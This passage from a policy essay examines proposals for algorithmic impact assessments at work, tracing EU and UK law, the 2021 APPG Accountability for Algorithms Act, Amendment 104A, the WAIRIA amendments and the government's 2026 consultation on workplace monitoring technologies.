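
However, the Met could decline to consult its staff because Article 35 leaves so much to the organisation's own judgment. There was also little outside scrutiny. A Home Office minister told Parliament that the department does not review police forces' DPIAs (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police*, 2026). The mayor's office blocked a larger contract with Palantir in May 2026, but on procurement grounds. It then allowed the pilot to continue for 12 months while the Met ran a new procurement (Police Professional, *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension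 to Palantir pilot*).

An assessment based on the Good Work Charter would also have raised questions about the work itself. Jukes wrote that the pilot had found 7,000 anomalies that might indicate "error or manipulation". Some may be innocent mistakes, and it matters a great deal to an officer how the force tells mistakes from manipulation and what happens in the meantime. A thorough DPIA could cover this under fairness. On balance, the case supports Kelly-Lyth and Thomas more strongly on who should take part in an assessment than on what it should cover.

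### One assessment for several duties

If Parliament required an AIA separate from the DPIA, the warehouse would have to describe the same software twice. It would also need a health and safety risk assessment of the picking targets. IFOW's 2021 briefing suggested that the AIA could instead be a single assessment that meets several duties.

The retailer would describe the system and identify the people affected only once, then use the trial results for each legal question. Injuries in the heavy aisle would go into the health and safety findings, the treatment of disabled pickers into the equality findings, and the tracking of movements into the DPIA. The same consultation could inform all of them, but the conclusions should stay separate because the legal tests differ. Processing can be proportionate under data protection law and still be part of a system that discriminates, and an overall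 verdict of "acceptable" would hide the discrimination.

The UK GDPR already has a way to avoid duplicate assessments. Under Article 35(10), an organisation does not need a separate DPIA if it has already carried one out as part of a "general impact assessment" required by domestic law. The exemption applies only to processing needed to meet a legal obligation or perform a public task. A private employer usually relies on other grounds, such as its legitimate interests, so Parliament would have to widen the exemption to cover the warehouse. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas may have chosen a different approach.

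Employers' organisations doubt that a new duty is needed. BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations across Europe, argued in a December 2023 policy note that the EU should avoid "red tape" that makes algorithmic management harder to introduce. It said that few traditional workplaces used algorithmic management yet, that the evidence was limited, and that existing rules on data protection, discrimination, health and safety and consultation already covered most of the risks. It preferred a code of ethical principles, drawn up with unions and adaptable over time.

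BusinessEurope also pointed to OECD surveys in which 45 percent of workers who used AI in finance and 43 percent of those in manufacturing thought it had made their managers treat them more fairly. But the note acknowledged that workers managed by algorithms were less positive than those who used AI in other ways.

The objection is strong against a duty that merely adds another form, but much weaker against an umbrella assessment, which could reduce paperwork for employers that already meet their obligations. Most of the extra work would come from obligations that employers have skipped, and from consultation and monitoring, which would take every employer time. A small firm buying a standard scheduling tool might reasonably ask for a shorter process, or for the vendor to do part of the work. A voluntary code would involve even less work, but the ICO's findings give little reason to expect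 employers to follow one when several of them had not followed the law.

### Newer duties in the EU

The EU has since created two further duties that resemble parts of the proposal. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, who may be affected, how they might be harmed, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It must send the results to a regulator. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the new assessment builds on it.

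The Act classes software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring at work as high-risk. But for these uses, Article 27 requires an assessment only from public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. A public hospital would have to assess its hiring software. A private warehouse would not, though it would have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Cantwell-Corn recalls that the European Parliament had wanted a broad duty, while the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, looked for ways to limit it to public bodies.

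Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, along with the other main duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. There is hardly any experience of applying it to learn from yet.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes much closer to what Kelly-Lyth and Thomas want. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Article 8 treats a platform's automated monitoring and decision-making as high-risk, so there is no dispute over whether the risk is high enough to require a DPIA. The platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives when it carries out the DPIA, and give the representatives the finished document.

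Article 10 also requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how automated decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, it must act, and may have to change the system or stop using it. Together, the two articles address most of the DPIA's weaknesses, although the platform does not have to make the results public. But neither article covers a warehouse worker with an ordinary contract, even if the software is nearly identical.

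For now, many platform workers do not get it either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four did so in time. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists alongside them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the others were still debating bills. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, report that the chamber representing Germany's states was still calling on the government to present a draft this autumn.

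### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain has largely kept the DPIA unchanged but relaxed the rules on automated decisions. An earlier data bill, which never became law, would have replaced the DPIA with a narrower assessment and removed the requirement to consider necessity and proportionality. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the DPIA's protections and weaknesses. In July 2026, the UK text of Article 35 still had the original wording on what triggers a DPIA, what it must contain and when to seek people's views.

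The 2025 Act's change to the rules on automated decisions matters more. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone, with limited exceptions. BusinessEurope relied on that right when it argued that EU law already ruled out fully automated management. The 2025 Act lets British organisations make such decisions much more freely, though tighter limits remain when a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. An employer must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human look at it.

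A hiring system that rejects applicants without anyone reading their CVs is therefore easier to justify in Britain than it was. The ICO says that employers who use automated decisions in recruitment need a DPIA, so the assessment now has to provide some of the protection that a general restriction used to provide. This is awkward for Kelly-Lyth and Thomas, who want the assessment and the restriction to operate together. The new safeguards also depend on employers recognising when a decision has been made by software alone. Keystone Law's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI, recruitment* (2026) quotes the ICO's key finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on such decisions, often without realising it. Employers who don't realise it are unlikely to tell rejected applicants that they can ask for a human review.

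## How the idea was put to the UK Parliament and government

British parliamentarians proposed a duty to assess workplace algorithms about two years before Kelly-Lyth and Thomas's article appeared, and peers have since tried to add such a duty to several bills. The Institute for the Future of Work was involved in most of these attempts. Its *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) traces them to the Good Work Charter and the Pissarides Review, a research programme on automation at work, rather than to the article.

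### The Accountability for Algorithms Act

The APPG on the Future of Work held an inquiry into AI at work between May and July 2021, with IFOW as its research partner. The inquiry's main recommendation was a new law, the Accountability for Algorithms Act. Companies and public bodies would have to assess any algorithmic system with significant impacts on work or workers, starting at the design stage. They would then have to act on their findings, disclose them, and keep assessing the system while it was in use.

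Every assessment would include a section on equality. The barrister Helen Mountfield had told the inquiry that the Equality Act does not generally oblige employers or software designers to think about discrimination in advance. A worker can sue, but only after the harm has happened.

The group chose not to limit the duty to AI, because it is often hard to separate AI from other software that makes important decisions. In the imaginary warehouse, a rule that gives the fastest pickers first choice of shifts needs only a sorted list, but it could do as much harm as a machine-learning model. The duty would also extend along the supply chain, so both the vendor and the retailer would have obligations.

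The group proposed that Parliament set the aim and basic requirements of an assessment and leave the method to a statutory code and sector guidance. It also wanted some independent evaluation, which partly addresses Selbst's concern about firms assessing themselves. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which at the time brought together the regulators for data protection, competition and communications, would handle enforcement and gain the power to suspend a system or impose conditions on its use.

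The group's proposal, like the article's, combined assessment with general rights. Workers would have a right to a full explanation of a system's purpose and effects, and to be involved in its design and use. Unions would have a right to be consulted on high-risk tools. In TUC polling that the group cited, only 31 percent of workers agreed that staff at their workplace were consulted before new technology was introduced.

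IFOW attached draft clauses to its 2021 briefing, but the government did not introduce an Accountability for Algorithms Act. Supporters turned to bills already before Parliament.

### Thomas's evidence in 2023

The first opportunity was the Conservatives' Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have replaced the DPIA with a narrower "assessment of high risk processing". Thomas gave evidence on it to a House of Commons committee, and her answers appear in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)*.

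She asked for a duty on employers to tell workers in advance about any AI that would significantly affect them, including how and why it would be used. She also wanted consultation throughout design and deployment, continued monitoring, and a separate obligation to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment.

The bill's new assessment would no longer have "data protection" in its name, and Thomas saw this as a chance for Parliament to make clear that, at least in workplaces, it had to cover effects on work itself. This reading was optimistic, since the clause was meant to reduce paperwork, but it gave the bill's critics something specific to amend.

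### Amendment 104A

Two Labour peers, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch and Lord Knight, tabled the amendment in March 2024, when Labour was in opposition. Knight had co-chaired the 2021 inquiry. The text is in the UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, under the heading "Algorithmic impact assessment at work".

The duty would apply to an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data in a workplace, if the outcome was likely to affect any of eight things:

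- equality;
- access to employment;
- pay;
- contractual status;
- terms and conditions;
- mental and physical health;
- lawful association, such as joining a union;
- training and development.

Before starting, the organisation would have to identify the people likely to be affected, set up a process for evaluating the risks, and record its definitions, metrics and methods. It would also have to let those people or their representatives take part in consultation and review. Afterwards it would make "reasonable and proportionate" changes and give workers a summary on request.

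Workers could also ask for further documents, including any the employer could reasonably get from someone else. At the warehouse, this might have let pickers see the vendor's explanation of how it calculates targets. The amendment gave the retailer a reason to insist on that information before buying, though it put no duty on the vendor.

Lord Bassam, who introduced the amendment for Labour, said that significant impacts on workers should automatically count as high risk. The clause as drafted was weaker, because it applied only to processing that was both high-risk and likely to affect work. An employer could avoid the assessment by deciding that its processing was not high-risk, as it can with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Labour had separate amendments to define high-risk processing, so 104A depended partly on those.

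The clause may also have been in the wrong place. It would have come after section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in the part on processing by the police and other law enforcement bodies. Ordinary employers are subject to Article 35 of the UK GDPR instead. Parliament would probably have had to move the clause for it to apply to a private warehouse.

### The minister's reply in 2024

Peers debated amendment 104A on 25 March 2024 in Grand Committee, where the Lords examine a bill in detail but do not vote (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024). Bassam presented the assessment alongside general rules, including a ban on data processing that breaches the Equality Act and safeguards for decisions that are only partly automated. The Institute for the Future of Work backed the proposal (*IFOW supporting amendments to DPDI to mandate the undertaking Algorithmic Impact Assessments*).

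Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI, replied that the amendment was unnecessary. He said that data protection law already had sufficient safeguards, and that human rights, employment and equality law ensured that employers informed and consulted employees about "any workplace developments".

That last claim was too strong. The next government wrote in its 2026 consultation document that the law requires employers to consult staff only in limited circumstances, such as on health and safety or after staff validly request a formal consultation arrangement. TUC polling also suggests that most workers do not see consultation happening.

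Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked why private employers should not have a standard like the one government departments were starting to use to publish details of their algorithms. Camrose said he was "not philosophically averse" to such regulation, but doubted it could come soon and wanted the public sector to go first.

Two days later, on 27 March, Camrose defended the bill's approach to automated decisions with a more general argument that applies equally to AIAs (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024). He said that detailed requirements encourage organisations to follow a process, whereas a focus on outcomes encourages them to take responsibility for results. The poor DPIAs that the ICO found in recruitment show that box-ticking is a real danger.

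But an employer cannot take responsibility for results it has not looked for. When Baroness Jones asked where the bill set out the outcomes, Camrose said there was no single list. Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had spent about 15 years running digital services, defended DPIAs. She found them tedious to prepare, but said they forced engineers to explain in plain English what they were building and what could go wrong. She also warned that safety is very hard to add to a finished product.

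The bill ran out of time before the July 2024 general election. Labour won the election and introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* describes as the earlier bill's replacement. Peers tabled a further amendment about workers, 123C, in December 2024. The resulting 2025 Act did not include an AIA.

In April 2024 the TUC published a complete bill of its own, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It would have required a "Workplace AI Risk Assessment" before an employer used AI for high-risk decisions. Like the article, it combined assessment with firmer rules, including a right to a personal explanation and limits on emotion recognition technology.

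### Workplace AI risk and impact assessments

In June 2025 Clement-Jones proposed a similar duty in amendments to the Employment Rights Bill, Labour's main reform of employment law. He called it a workplace AI risk and impact assessment, or WAIRIA. Moving the proposal from data protection law to employment law meant that the duty no longer depended on whether the processing of personal data was high-risk. It would apply before an employer developed or introduced any AI system that might have significant risks or impacts on employment rights and conditions.

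The Institute for the Future of Work said the relevant impacts included effects on access to work, work allocation, pay, contractual terms, and physical or mental health. The employer would record the system's purpose and functions, assess its likely effects, consult the people affected and their representatives, and identify what it would change in response. Clement-Jones suggested the Good Work Charter as a checklist.

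The WAIRIA was much more precise than 104A about review. An employer would have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, after any substantial change to the system, and whenever evidence emerged of a significant unforeseen risk. If injuries rose in the warehouse's heavy aisle, for example, the retailer would have to repeat the assessment without waiting for the next annual review.

The amendments were narrower in scope than the 2021 proposal, though, because they defined an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The vendor's software for predicting picking speeds would probably qualify, but a fixed rule for ranking pickers and assigning shifts in that order might not. An employer could then assess the targets, leave out the shift rule, and miss what happened to the injured picker.

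The amendments also left much of the enforcement for later. The Fair Work Agency, a new public body for enforcing employment rights, would have had to issue guidance within six months on how to conduct, disclose and enforce the assessments. Guidance cannot normally create penalties, so the duty would probably have needed further legislation to be enforced effectively.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own amendments on AI at work, proposed in *Amendment 148* that safeguards for automated decisions could form part of the DPIA that employers already carry out. This would be less disruptive and avoid a second document, but the assessment would keep the DPIA's uncertain threshold unless Parliament changed that too.

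### Labour's reasons for declining

According to IFOW's record of the June debate, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch replied for the government. She had tabled 104A 15 months earlier, but now pointed to employers' existing duties under data protection law and to the safeguards for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Camrose had previously given a similar answer, which Labour had found unsatisfactory.

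Her other, stronger reason was that the government had left AI and monitoring out of the Employment Rights Bill so that it could consider "the full suite of options" and consult on them properly. A duty on every employer that uses AI would affect a very large number of firms, and there was little evidence of what an assessment would cost them. She promised a consultation and said IFOW would be welcome to contribute.

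Clement-Jones proposed the WAIRIA again on 21 July in Amendment 111ZA, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025). The amendment provided for guidance from the Fair Work Agency within six months. He put more weight on jobs than before, saying that AI could displace between one and three million jobs in the UK and that more than half the workforce lacked essential digital skills. Assessing one employer's system could do little about job losses on that scale, so the case for the WAIRIA still depended mainly on how employers treat the workers they keep. The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law without the proposed duty.

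### The 2026 consultation

The UK government took about 13 months to open the consultation it had promised. Kate Dearden, the minister for employment rights, still described it as forthcoming in a written answer of 9 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026). The government published the consultation, *Make Work Pay* (2026), on 8 July, with responses due by 30 September.

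It concerns "workplace monitoring technologies", defined broadly to include digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers or use it to make decisions, whether or not they involve AI. The warehouse's targets and its shift rule would both count. Job applicants may be less well covered, because the document's examples of decisions include promotion, shifts and dismissal but not hiring. By contrast, both 104A and the WAIRIA included access to work.

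The government accepts that employers do not always understand or follow existing law. The document sets out eight principles of good practice, several of which resemble parts of an AIA. Under these principles, employers should, for example, check whether a scoring system disadvantages disabled staff and agree regular dates with worker representatives for reviewing the technology. The document restates the duty to carry out a DPIA and offers three options for going further, but it does not propose a new impact assessment.

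Option A is a statutory code of practice. A tribunal could raise a worker's compensation by up to 25 percent if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. The worker would first have to win a claim on other grounds, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. A worker who kept getting the worst shifts might have no such claim. Agency staff and others who are not employees can bring fewer kinds of claim, so the code would help them less.

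Option B would require employers to consult and negotiate with a union, or with elected representatives where there is no union, before introducing monitoring technology. Employers would have to aim for agreement but could go ahead without it. Option C is guidance with no legal force. It would be quick to update, but the government concedes it might have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice.

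Option B comes closest to the earlier proposals. The table compares them.

| | APPG on the Future of Work, 2021 | Amendment 104A, 2024 | WAIRIA, June 2025 | Option B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Algorithmic system with significant impacts on work or workers | High-risk data processing likely to affect work | AI system that may significantly affect employment rights and conditions | New or significantly changed monitoring technology |
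| **Content** | Risks and other impacts, always including equality | People affected, process for evaluating risks, methods | Purpose, functions, risks and response | No assessment |
| **Consultation** | Right for workers to be involved | Consultation and review by those affected or their representatives | Consultation with those affected and their representatives | Negotiation with a union or elected representatives |
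| **Disclosure** | Access for workers, at least to a summary | Summary on request, and a right to seek more | Left to guidance | Information for workers, details undecided |
| **Review** | Throughout the system's life | Ongoing, with no fixed interval | Yearly, after major changes, and when new risks emerge | Possibly new talks after significant changes |
| **Enforcement** | Regulators able to suspend a system | No specific penalty | Left to guidance | Employment tribunals |

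Option B gives workers more bargaining power than 104A or the WAIRIA would have, because an employer that has to negotiate must at least respond to objections. The government also asks whether some high-risk systems should need the representatives' agreement, which would be a form of co-determination, an approach Adams and Wenckebach favour. It asks whether employers that skip the process should have to suspend the technology, but suggests elsewhere that remedies could focus on compensation instead.

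Option B does not include the assessment that Atkinson and Collins want alongside bargaining. The government has not yet decided what information employers would have to give representatives, and it could include an assessment.

The government also worries that monitoring technology often arrives gradually, through pilots and updates, which makes it hard to say when an employer must consult. The WAIRIA's yearly review was a reasonable answer to this. Repeated negotiations would take everyone more time than repeated assessments, so a yearly assessment could also help decide when new talks are worthwhile.

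Jones had spoken of considering every option, but an AIA is not among the three. Respondents could still propose one, because the document asks whether the government should consider anything else. The CBI's *Tell us how new workplace monitoring rules could affect your business* (2026), published on 24 July, invited members to shape the business group's response.

The government has promised to publish a reply after analysing the responses. It has not committed to any of the options, and says it may do nothing if the evidence does not show a clear problem. It could issue a code under existing powers, but a duty to consult and negotiate would need a new Act of Parliament.
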